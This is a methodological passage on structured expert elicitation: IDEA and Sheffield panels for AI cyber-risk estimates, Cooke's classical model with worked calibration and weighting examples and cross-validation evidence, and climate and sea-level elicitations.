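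The experts' estimates of quantities varied most, and they spread further apart as the AI system became more capable, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. An expert can at most double a baseline probability of 50%, but can multiply the number of attackers by 20. The experts may also have had less evidence about quantities, since knowing that an AI system can solve a technical exercise is little help in predicting how many people will take up crime.

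Two sets of answers suggest that the experts may not have taken in all the information. The estimate at a third of the baseline, mentioned earlier, implied that AI would make attackers much less effective, which the expert probably didn't mean. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability. That expert may have concluded that AI makes no difference to that part of an attack, or may have been tired and wanted to finish the form. An online form could ask experts to confirm any estimate that falls below the baseline or stays the same at every level, and their written reasons could then show which explanation is right.

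Asking fewer questions would help most. The organisers could ask about three levels of capability instead of five and interpolate between them, which would cut the number of estimates from 50 to 30. They could also repeat a few questions near the end of the form. If an expert's two answers differed widely, the organisers would know to trust her other late answers less.

Neither study can show that discussion made the estimates more accurate, because nobody knows the true answers.

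### Choosing IDEA, SHELF or neither

IDEA suits an exercise with many questions and experts who can't easily meet. It also works better when a decision-maker needs to see how far the experts disagree, or when some panellists might hesitate to contradict a senior colleague in public. Most AI risk models need dozens of estimates from busy people at competing organisations, so IDEA suits them.

The Sheffield framework is worth the effort for the few quantities that largely determine the result. In a cybercrime model, these might be the number of groups that adopt a new tool and the average loss per attack. SaferAI's experts disagreed most about quantities like these, and a day spent discussing their reasons could be more useful than another round of estimates. The organisers need a skilled facilitator and a panel whose members are willing to argue with one another. A study can use IDEA for most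 of its estimates and hold a Sheffield workshop on the two or three that matter most.

Sometimes neither method is suitable. Specialists in biological weapons may be unable to explain their reasoning to the group without revealing dangerous or classified details, so separate interviews are safer. If one person on the panel employs or funds several of the others, they may not feel free to disagree, even in an anonymous second estimate. A panel of hundreds can't hold a useful conversation, so Delphi suits it better. If the first estimates differ mainly because the experts read the question differently, the organisers should rewrite it and start again before anyone discusses the answer.

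## Weighting experts by test questions: Cooke's classical model

In a Sheffield workshop or an equally weighted IDEA exercise, an expert whose ranges usually miss the truth can have as much influence as the best-calibrated expert. In Cooke's classical model, the analyst treats each expert's probabilities as a statistical hypothesis, tests it on calibration questions, and uses the result to set the expert's weight.

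### The calibration score

Each expert privately gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for both the calibration questions and the target questions. These quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, each true value has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest interval, a 45% chance for each of the two middle ones, and a 5% chance for the highest. The analyst tests this in four steps:

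1. Count the shares of the N true values that fell in the four intervals. Call these shares s.
2. Compare s with the expected shares, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), by calculating I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p). An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart.
3. Calculate 2N·I. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, this number approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that describes how much such counts vary by chance.
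4. Find the chance that a value drawn from this distribution exceeds 2N·I. This chance is the calibration score.

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten questions. The true values fall in A's intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, so

2N·I = 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89,

which gives a score of 0.83. B's counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so

2N·I = 20 × [0.8 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.45)] ≈ 27,

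which gives a score of 0.000005. The score falls very quickly as an expert's ranges miss more often:

| True values in the four intervals | Ranges that missed | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 | 27 | 0.000005 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 16 | 0.001 |

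The expert in the last row captured every true value but scored badly because her medians were always too high.

Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea, Nane and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis*, describe two invented experts whose answers differ only in their medians on four of ten questions. One expert's medians on those four questions equal the true values, yet she scores 0.39 and the other expert scores 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as lying below it.

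The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation when there are only ten questions. No set of ten results can match the expected shares more closely than A's, so the exact chance of a fit at least as poor as hers is 100%, while the curve gives 83%. An expert needs at least 20 questions to score 1.

### The information score

The analyst also scores each expert's informativeness, which requires a background range for each question. This range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave. For calibration questions, it also includes the true value. The analyst usually extends the range by 10% at each end, which is called the overshoot.

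Suppose the target question is how many days a company will take to notice an intrusion, and a third expert, C, joins the panel. A's quantiles are 20, 40 and 80 days, B's are 100, 105 and 110, and C's are 30, 60 and 120. The answers span 20 to 120 days, so the background range runs from 10 to 130.

The analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals and compares the result with a flat distribution over the whole background range. If an interval has probability p and covers a share r of the background range, the information score for the question is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the four intervals. A's intervals cover 10, 20, 40 and 50 of the 120 days, which gives a score of 0.45. B's much narrower range gives 1.95. An expert's overall information score is the average of her scores on the calibration questions.

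An expert's information score depends on where she concentrates her probability, not just on the width of her range. On a background range of 0 to 100, quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score about the same as quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, because the first set puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, since one extreme answer widens the background range and raises everyone else's score. When the answers span more than four orders of magnitude, Hanea and colleagues advise a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale.

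### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores, provided that her calibration score reaches a cut-off. Experts below the cut-off get no weight. With invented information scores and a cut-off of 0.05, the example gives:

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 85% |
| B | 0.000005 | 2.0 | 0.00001 | 0% |
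| C | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 15% |

B is twice as informative as A, but A's calibration score is about 160,000 times higher, so B would get almost no weight even without a cut-off. Calibration also dominates the weights in real panels. Among 322 experts in older studies, information scores ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81, while calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands. Cooke intended calibration to dominate, because narrow ranges that miss the truth are worse for a decision-maker than no ranges at all.

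The analyst then averages the experts' distributions for the target question using these weights:

| Distribution | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Chance of more than 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 80 | 3% |
| B | 100 | 105 | 110 | 95% |
| C | 30 | 60 | 120 | 20% |
| Equal weights | 23 | 73 | 114 | 39% |
| Performance weights | 20 | 44 | 103 | 6% |

Performance weighting leaves only a small probability that the intrusion goes unnoticed for more than 100 days. That is sensible if B is overconfident, but the formula doesn't consider the experts' reasons, and B may have good ones. An analyst who sees a gap as large as 39% versus 6% should read B's rationale before discarding his answer.

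Analysts usually let software choose the cut-off. The program drops experts one at a time, starting with the worst calibrated. Each time, it scores the combined distribution on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, then keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of the calibration and information scores. This search can't separate experts who tie. In a defence study with 13 calibration questions, three experts shared the best possible calibration score, but the combination of all three scored worse than any of them alone.

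An expert with no weight can still affect the result, because her answers help set the background range. In a study of melting ice sheets, removing one such expert from the panel cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Global and item weights

The weights above are global weights, which are the same for every question. With item weights, the analyst replaces each expert's average information score with her score on the specific question. On the intrusion question, A scores 0.45 and C only 0.13, so A's weight rises to 97%, C's falls to 3%, and the combined median drops from 44 days to 41.

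Item weights let an expert reduce her influence on a question she knows little about by giving a wide range. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, caution that experts don't always do this successfully. Hanea and colleagues report that across 74 studies, item weights gave a more informative combination than global weights in 57% of cases but a better-calibrated one in only 21%.

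### Rewarding honest answers

A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert gets her best expected score only by stating her true beliefs. The Brier score, which is based on the squared error of each probability forecast, is strictly proper. But a rule that rewards honesty on each forecast can still score a poorly calibrated expert above a better-calibrated one.

Nane and Cooke illustrate this with two invented forecasters who each give 1,000 daily probabilities of rain. When the first says 45%, it rains on 45 days out of 100, and her other forecasts are equally well calibrated. When the second says 45%, it rains on 1 day out of 100, and when he says 55%, on 99. He gets the better Brier score because his forecasts separate wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. Someone who knew the pattern could use them well, but anyone who took his 45% at face value would be badly misled. Cooke therefore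 scores calibration separately, over the whole set of answers.

The product of calibration and information is strictly proper only as the number of questions grows large, and only with a cut-off. The information score has no upper limit, so without a cut-off an expert could in principle make up for very poor calibration with extremely narrow ranges. The cut-off must be above zero, but the theory doesn't determine how high it should be.

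With few questions, experts still have a small incentive to overstate their certainty. Suppose an expert's beliefs follow bell curves and her information score is 1. If she answers ten questions and presents her 85% ranges as 90% ranges, the expected product of her scores rises by about 3%. Few experts would work this out, and the gain is too small to matter much. Wanting to look knowledgeable is probably a stronger reason to give narrow ranges, and explaining the scoring beforehand may help counter it.

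### What makes a good calibration question

Calibration questions should be as similar as possible to the target questions, so that skill at one is likely to carry over to the other. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment in which Cooke compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers had significantly better calibration and information scores on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on questions outside their field, so a general-knowledge quiz would not have identified the better experts.

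Ideally, experts answer calibration questions by making predictions in their own field that organisers can check soon afterwards. For example, experts who will estimate the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030 could first estimate recent figures from an official report due out next month. If no such report is coming, organisers can use unpublished past results from the same field, predictions from a neighbouring field or, as a last resort, past results from a neighbouring field.

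Hanea and colleagues advise asking calibration and target questions in exactly the same form, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. In a couple of studies, experts who gave better quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The calibration questions should also make experts weigh several sources of uncertainty, as the target questions do, rather than just test their memory. If an expert could look up the answers, an analyst should be present, at least by video, while the expert answers.

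Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and colleagues now suggest at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that Robert Clemen, a critic of the method, also thought it probably needs more than ten. The 49 studies that Nane and Cooke analysed used between seven and 21 calibration questions, and 21 of the studies used exactly ten. More questions make the scores more reliable but take up experts' time and may tire them before they reach the target questions. Mixing calibration and target questions spreads the fatigue evenly across both.

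### Luck, hard questions and related questions

Weights based on ten or so questions depend partly on luck. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, point out that the same experts would probably get different weights from another set of questions. They tried moving the least certain weights towards the panel's average, but tests on two studies were inconclusive. Analysts can at least check how fragile the weights are by removing one expert or calibration question at a time and recalculating the result, as *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement* describes.

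Some calibration questions surprise almost every expert. In another ice-sheet study, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Nane and Cooke looked at where each true value fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. An unlucky choice of questions can therefore lower the whole panel's scores, which makes it risky to compare experts from different panels.

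Related questions cause a further problem. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo 2026) examines a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 calibration questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge in attacks would make an expert's ranges too low in many regions at once, and the chi-square test would count this one surprise as several separate errors.

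In Calleo's simulations, 26% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on 30 related questions, although only about 5% should have. With 100 questions related in the same way, 62% did. Adding questions made the problem worse because the test counted each one as independent evidence. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though other reasonable assumptions gave figures from about 8 to 15.

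The simplest correction is to replace N in the formula with the equivalent number of independent questions. Suppose ten questions are equivalent to only five independent ones. An expert whose ranges missed on six of the ten, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, then scores 0.06 instead of 0.002 and passes a cut-off of 0.05. Existing software has a setting for this, but an analyst could misuse it to rescue a favoured expert. The organisers should choose the value before they see the answers, or report results with and without the correction.

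The correction makes the scores fairer but doesn't necessarily improve the combined forecast. In Calleo's simulated panels, forecasts made with the corrected weights predicted new quantities about as well as those made with the original weights, or slightly worse, because the original scores mostly penalised experts who really were poorly calibrated.

### When one expert takes nearly all the weight

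Calibration scores can differ so much that one expert gets all or nearly all of the weight. All 15 experts that Calleo scored in the political violence study had calibration scores below 0.001, but one of them got 98% of the weight because the others were even worse calibrated. In a study of oil markets and economic growth, one of six experts got all the weight with a calibration score of 0.011.

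Low calibration scores are common. Of 453 experts in the 45 studies that Calleo reanalysed, 75% scored below 0.05. A panel may still contain one or two well-calibrated people, and the method is designed to rely on them. But if everyone did badly, an expert can receive 98% of the weight and still give poor estimates. Organisers should therefore publish the calibration scores alongside the weights.

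Setting the cut-off to zero spreads the weight more widely. In Calleo's simulated panels of eight, the usual procedure spread the weight over the equivalent of fewer than one and a half experts. Removing the cut-off raised this to about three or four and improved predictions of new quantities. Doing so gives up the theoretical guarantee that honest answers earn the most weight in the long run, but that guarantee is weak with only ten questions. When the whole panel is very poorly calibrated, removing the cut-off may not help much, because the least bad expert can still outscore the others by a factor of thousands. Hanea and colleagues think equal weights are likely to be a much better choice then.

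## Whether performance weights improve predictions

Cooke's model fits its weights to the calibration questions, so scoring the weighted combination on those questions overstates its performance. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights. The target questions would be ideal, but their answers usually remain unknown.

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reports results from 45 expert panels. In all but one panel, performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information scores than equal weights. But these scores were calculated on the same questions used to set the weights, and Cooke and Goossens acknowledged that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to fit them.

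One of the panels allowed a fairer test. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 calibration questions about office rents in Dutch cities. They also predicted 15 rents for buildings that an investment firm managed, and the actual rents became known a year later. Performance weighting gave one portfolio manager all the weight. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) gives scores that appear to be for those 15 rents. The manager scored 0.35 for calibration and 0.67 for information, while the equally weighted combination scored 0.18 and 0.17. The manager did better on both measures, but this was only one panel.

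### Leaving one question out

When the answers to the target questions are unknown, researchers test performance weights by cross-validation. They use some of the calibration questions, called the training set, to set each expert's weight, and score the weighted combination on the rest.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested performance weights by removing one question at a time, recalculating the weights from the remaining questions and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well about one time in five.

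Lin and Cheng, of Yuan Ze University in Taiwan, applied the same technique to more of the Delft studies. They found that performance weights did significantly better across 28 studies, but when they extended the test to 40 in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), they found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke caution in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ widely from the published ones.

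Cooke replied that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly, so the combined forecast predicts the missing answer worse. He later illustrated this with a coin that one expert thinks has an 80% chance of heads and another thinks has a 20% chance. After five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. When this is repeated for each of the ten tosses, the weighted forecasts make the actual results look about a hundred times less likely than a constant 50% forecast does.

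Five heads in ten is the worst case for the weighted forecasts, though. With seven heads, the same procedure would favour them over a constant 50% by a factor of 1.6. Averaged over many samples, leaving out one question at a time is fair for any score that is a sum of scores on individual questions. Cooke's calibration score depends on the whole set of answers, so his objection is partly valid, but weaker than the example suggests.

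Cooke also ran his own test on the 13 usable studies with at least 16 calibration questions. He split each study's questions in half and used each half to set weights for predicting the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He gave the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, which is still small. The true probability is less certain because the two comparisons from each study involve the same experts.

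### Trying many splits

In 2014 Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tried every possible split of the calibration questions, which means 1,022 splits for a study with ten questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of 62 studies. Some of these were parts of a larger study with the same experts, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 62 separate studies.

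Colson and Cooke used a corrected version of Eggstaff's code on 33 newer studies. They tried every way of splitting the questions into training and test sets, but based their main comparison on splits with 80% of the questions in the training set, because much smaller training sets made the weights erratic. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies. With 20% training sets, they did better in only 19, which could easily be chance. The 80% rule is still sensible, because weights based on two or three questions hardly resemble those a real study would use.

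The performance-weighted combination typically scored 3.4 times as high as the equally weighted one on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on held-back questions. The ratio varied widely between studies, from 7.5 in a study of flight crew errors to less than 0.5 in one about surgical procedures.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the results for the first 33 didn't change, performance weights did better in all 16 added studies.

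| Test | Studies | Training set | Wins for performance weights | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | All questions but one | 9 of 14 | A critic of the method |
| Lin and Cheng | 40 | All questions but one | No significant difference | Researchers outside Delft |
| Cooke | 13 | Half the questions | 20 of 26 comparisons | The method's inventor |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 | A team including Mazzuchi, later Cooke's co-author |
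| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 80% of the questions | 26 of 33 | The inventor and a colleague |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 80% of the questions | 42 of 49 | The inventor and two colleagues |

The two tests by people with no tie to Cooke were the least favourable to performance weights, but they were also the ones that left out a single question, so the table can't show whether the technique or the researchers' allegiance made the difference. Cooke and colleagues do report that Kevin Wilson, in two papers on the older studies, also found that equal weights performed worse. The data are public, so an independent team could repeat the later tests with its own code.

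Performance weights usually predict better than equal weights, but they can be unreliable in a particular study. In the 20-expert ice-sheet study described earlier, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 possible training sets of 13 of the 16 calibration questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might choose equal weights when performance weights do better on the training questions but worse on the held-back ones.

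### Calibration, informativeness and the median

Most of these wins are on the product of a calibration score and an informativeness score, so a combination can win by being much more informative even if it is somewhat worse calibrated. This happened in the largest test, where performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on held-back questions, against 0.54 for equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues call this a modest penalty, since a perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5. But a study with ten calibration questions has only two left for the test, and scores on two questions barely separate good calibration from bad. If misses fall equally above and below the ranges, a combination whose 90% ranges contain the truth 88% of the time would average 0.54 on two questions, while one whose ranges contain it only 74% of the time would average 0.43. This conversion is rough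 because some studies had more test questions, but it suggests that performance weighting can lead to noticeable overconfidence.

Other evidence on calibration is more favourable to performance weights. In Cooke's test with half the questions, they were better calibrated in 13 comparisons, worse in seven and level in six. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compared five measures of calibration on the same 49 studies, and performance weights did better on four of them. The fifth measure overlooks important biases. However, Cooke was again a co-author, and applying other measures to the same studies does not replace testing the weights on new questions.

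In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke state that performance weighting is better calibrated and more informative overall. The calibration claim fits the results on training questions, but in their own cross-validation, performance weighting was less well calibrated on held-back questions. There is no strong evidence that performance weights improve calibration on new questions.

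The evidence on informativeness is much stronger. Performance weights roughly doubled the information score in the 33-study test, which corresponds to 90% ranges about half as long. They were also more informative in 22 of Cooke's 26 comparisons. Part of this gain is automatic, because averaging experts who disagree produces a wide distribution, and even an expert picked at random would on average be more informative than that. But most experts are badly calibrated, so a random pick would usually be poor, whereas performance weighting narrows the distribution without losing most of the calibration.

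A decision-maker who needs only a single best estimate may care more about how close the median is to the truth. Cooke and colleagues compared three estimates for 570 calibration questions: the average of the experts' medians (a stand-in for their best guesses), the median of the equally weighted distribution, and the median of the performance-weighted distribution. The typical error of the first was 1.46 times that of the second and 1.65 times that of the third. The second and third therefore reduced error by 32% and 39% relative to the first, although Cooke and colleagues describe the reductions as 46% and 65%.

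Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging whole distributions, which needs no calibration questions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and the true reduction may be smaller because this comparison doesn't seem to have used held-back questions.

Averaging experts' medians can give a poor estimate, as one question shows. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, probably because a few very high guesses pulled it up, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. Taking the median of the experts' medians would also limit the effect of outliers, but Cooke and colleagues didn't include that method.

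Eggstaff's team held questions back, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same studies in different splits, so their number makes the result look far more certain than it is. Cooke reported in 2008 that an earlier experiment had found no significant difference. Nane and Cooke found that good calibration is only weakly related to accurate point estimates. Performance weights probably improve the median a little, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for informativeness.

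### Are the differences between experts just luck?

Equal weights would make sense if experts' scores differed only by chance, perhaps because one was tired and another happened to know two of the answers. In a chapter of the book edited by Hanea and colleagues, Deniz Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke tested this "random expert hypothesis" on 44 studies. For each calibration question in a study, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to the same number of imaginary experts. They repeated this 1,000 times per study and compared the scores of the real and imaginary panels.

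Suppose one expert's ranges miss two of ten true values and another's miss eight. Their calibration scores might be 0.83 and 0.000005, which average about 0.41. If their answers are reshuffled, they might miss four and six, with scores of 0.10 and 0.002 and an average of 0.05. Reshuffling mixes good and bad answers, so if some experts are consistently better, the real panel should have a higher average score than most of the reshuffled ones. If the differences between experts are luck, this should happen in only about half the studies.

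The real panel beat most of the imaginary ones in 37 of the 44 studies. In 16 studies it beat more than 95% of them, which would happen in only about two studies by luck alone. The evidence was weaker in the 17 studies where experts had given five quantiles, partly because there were so few of these studies. Using all 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues estimated that the random expert hypothesis might be true for about a fifth of panels.

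Experts in most panels therefore differ in calibration. The test doesn't show whether an expert is always worse or was having a bad day, but a bad day would probably affect their answers to the target questions too, so a lower weight would still make sense.

Rejecting the random expert hypothesis does not require rejecting equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Experts can differ in skill even when ten questions are too few to show reliably who is better, and averaging cancels some of their errors. In the surgical study, for example, the real panel's average score was higher than in 91% of the reshuffles, yet performance weights did worse on held-back questions than in any of the other 32 studies that Colson and Cooke tested.

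### Structured and unstructured judgment

These tests compare ways of combining answers from experts who had all gone through a structured elicitation. They don't show how much better the results are than informal advice, which Hanea and colleagues say remains the more common choice. The comparison with averaged medians comes closest to testing this, but those experts had also given 5% and 95% quantiles, which may have made them think harder, so people answering a casual question might do worse. The Delphi studies described earlier provide some direct evidence, since anonymous feedback had a modest advantage over ordinary meetings in them.

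Forecasting tournaments provide separate evidence for choosing people by their record. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that the benefits of using superforecasters held across the forecasting systems it compared, and advises managers to use small, select crowds. Colson and Cooke point out that selecting superforecasters from a tournament's participants amounts to giving the other 98% no weight. But tournament forecasters can build a record over far more than ten questions, so their success doesn't show that ten questions are enough to set weights.

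A direct test of structured elicitation would randomly assign experts to give either a quick best guess or a full set of judgments under a protocol, on questions that resolve within a year. A third group could have as much time as the protocol takes but no structure, so that researchers could tell whether any improvement came from the protocol or from the extra thinking time.

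## Large elicitations on climate and public health

A few large elicitations on climate and disease are now old enough to compare with later evidence, and their organisers faced some of the difficulties that AI researchers face today.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a US panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, kept that range in its first three reports, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007).

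In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading US climate scientists, whom they asked for full probability distributions. Computer models already produced estimates, but experts can allow for the models' known flaws. Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, reports that preparing such interviews takes several months and that each is likely to last several hours. He found that attempts to speed up the process almost always gave shoddy results.

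The interviewer asks for the highest and lowest possible values first and the best estimate last, so that the best estimate doesn't become an anchor. The interviewer then tests the limits. In an example from Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a colleague estimating the longest a midday drive to the airport could take says 45 minutes, remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and settles on 65. In most of Morgan's studies, a junior researcher who had just reviewed the literature also attended and pointed out published results that contradicted the expert's answer. Sometimes the expert had forgotten them, but more often he knew them and explained why he distrusted them.

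*Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, describes this kind of challenge as quite effective against overconfidence. It reports that the usual training, in which experts answer encyclopedia questions to see how overconfident they are, has little or no effect.

Morgan and Keith drew each scientist's distribution as a separate row on one chart, with a box for the middle half and lines extending to the extremes. All but one of the 16 scientists largely agreed about climate sensitivity. They disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. They may have agreed more about sensitivity because they knew more about it, but they had also been reading the same range for it since 1979. Averaging the distributions would have hidden the one dissenter and the difference in how much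 the scientists agreed on the two questions.

The dissenter expected warming of well under 1 °C and gave a very narrow range. CCSP warns that an outlier can be right when everyone else is wrong, but in this case the IPCC now considers it virtually certain that sensitivity is above 1.5 °C.

Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists about three scenarios for the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. Even for a moderate increase in that energy by 2050, the experts' median estimates of warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C, and some experts' middle 50% ranges didn't overlap. All 14 named the response of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty.

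Ten of the 14 experts gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5 °C. The IPCC's 2007 report called 2 to 4.5 °C the "likely" range, meaning at least a 66% chance, which leaves about 17% on each side if the remainder is split evenly. Most of the experts therefore considered high values more likely than the IPCC did.

Carbon Commentary's *Are standard estimates of 'climate sensitivity' too low?* (2010) took the study as a sign that the usual figure of 3 °C was too low. It put the experts' estimate at nearly 3.5 °C and noted that all four who had also taken part in 1995 had raised theirs. By its rough calculation, the higher figure would triple the chance of 4 °C of warming by 2100, from 1%, the limit set by the British government's advisers, to about 3%.

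| Source | Best estimate | Likely range, or chance of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | About 3 °C | 2–4.5 °C |
| Zickfeld and colleagues, 2010 | Nearly 3.5 °C, by Carbon Commentary's account | Ten of 14 experts gave more than 17% to values above 4.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | None given | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3 °C | 2.5–4 °C |

The 2021 report also gave a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C. Together, its two ranges imply about a 10% chance of a value above 4.5 °C, so most of the 2010 panel now looks too pessimistic. But the IPCC's range is itself a judgment, and James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the true value is about 4.5 °C.

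Most of Zickfeld's experts also expected 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly. But the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity shrank by 40% between 2007 and 2021. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* attributes the narrowing to an unprecedented combination of lines of evidence, since the climate models had not converged. The experts seem to have underestimated how much research could reduce uncertainty, though only new interviews could show whether their distributions have narrowed as much as the IPCC's range.

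Millner, Calel and colleagues point out in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty* that interviews like these assume probabilities can capture what a scientist knows. That assumption is most doubtful for a question in the 2010 study, where 13 of the 14 experts gave at least a 50% chance that strong warming would commit the climate to a "basic state change" by 2200. That phrase is much vaguer than "climate sensitivity", which means much the same to everyone in the field.

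### Ice sheets and sea level

The IPCC's 2007 report left a gap in its sea-level projections because models couldn't predict how fast ice would flow into the sea. In a 2013 study, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall tried to fill that gap by asking about a dozen specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100, and using Cooke's model to combine their answers. The combined median was 29 cm, and the 95th percentile was 84 cm.

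Critics showed that the study's high-end figures were sensitive to assumptions the experts had never been asked about, such as the shape and minimum of the fitted curve. For example, a bell curve with the study's median and 95% quantile gives a 1 in 6,800 chance that the ice sheets add more than 1.5 metres, while a lognormal curve through the same two points gives 1 in 180.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, repeated the exercise with 22 specialists and two levels of warming:

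| Warming | Ice-sheet contribution by 2100, median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

This time the experts also judged how the ice sheets and the processes within them depend on each other, including at the extremes. Suppose Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica each have a median contribution of 10 cm and a 95% quantile of 30 cm, and each distribution is a bell curve. If the three are independent, the 95% quantile of their total is 65 cm. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair it is 79 cm, and if they always move together it is 90 cm. The median total is 30 cm in all three cases. Bamber and colleagues report that including dependence raised the study's estimates by roughly 15%.

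Bamber and colleagues then added the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming seawater, and found that a total rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 lay within the 90% range for high emissions. They recommended that planners consider such a rise. In a University of Bristol news release, Aspinall criticised the IPCC's previous report for concentrating on the "likely" range, which he said could lead to a poor evaluation of the true risks.

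The IPCC gave the study a limited role in its 2021 report. For very high emissions, its main projection was a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, based on processes it considered well enough understood. It also published a separate "low confidence" projection that drew on the 2019 elicitation and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. This raised the upper end of the range to 1.6 metres. The IPCC said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

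This approach seems sensible. A city choosing where to put a park can use the main range, while the designers of a flood barrier that must last a century can also look at the other range. Combining the two would have given the experts' tail estimates the same standing as well-tested physics, and omitting the second would have led planners to think the IPCC knew more than it did.

Later evidence on the tail is mixed. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and found that runaway cliff collapse was unlikely there this century. Other researchers have found seawater reaching farther beneath the glacier than they expected, which could speed up melting. Inès Otosaka and colleagues compiled satellite measurements showing that the ice sheets added about 1 mm a year to sea level in the late 2010s. At that rate they would add 10 cm in a century, so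 even the elicited median for 2 °C of warming would be reached only if ice loss speeds up.

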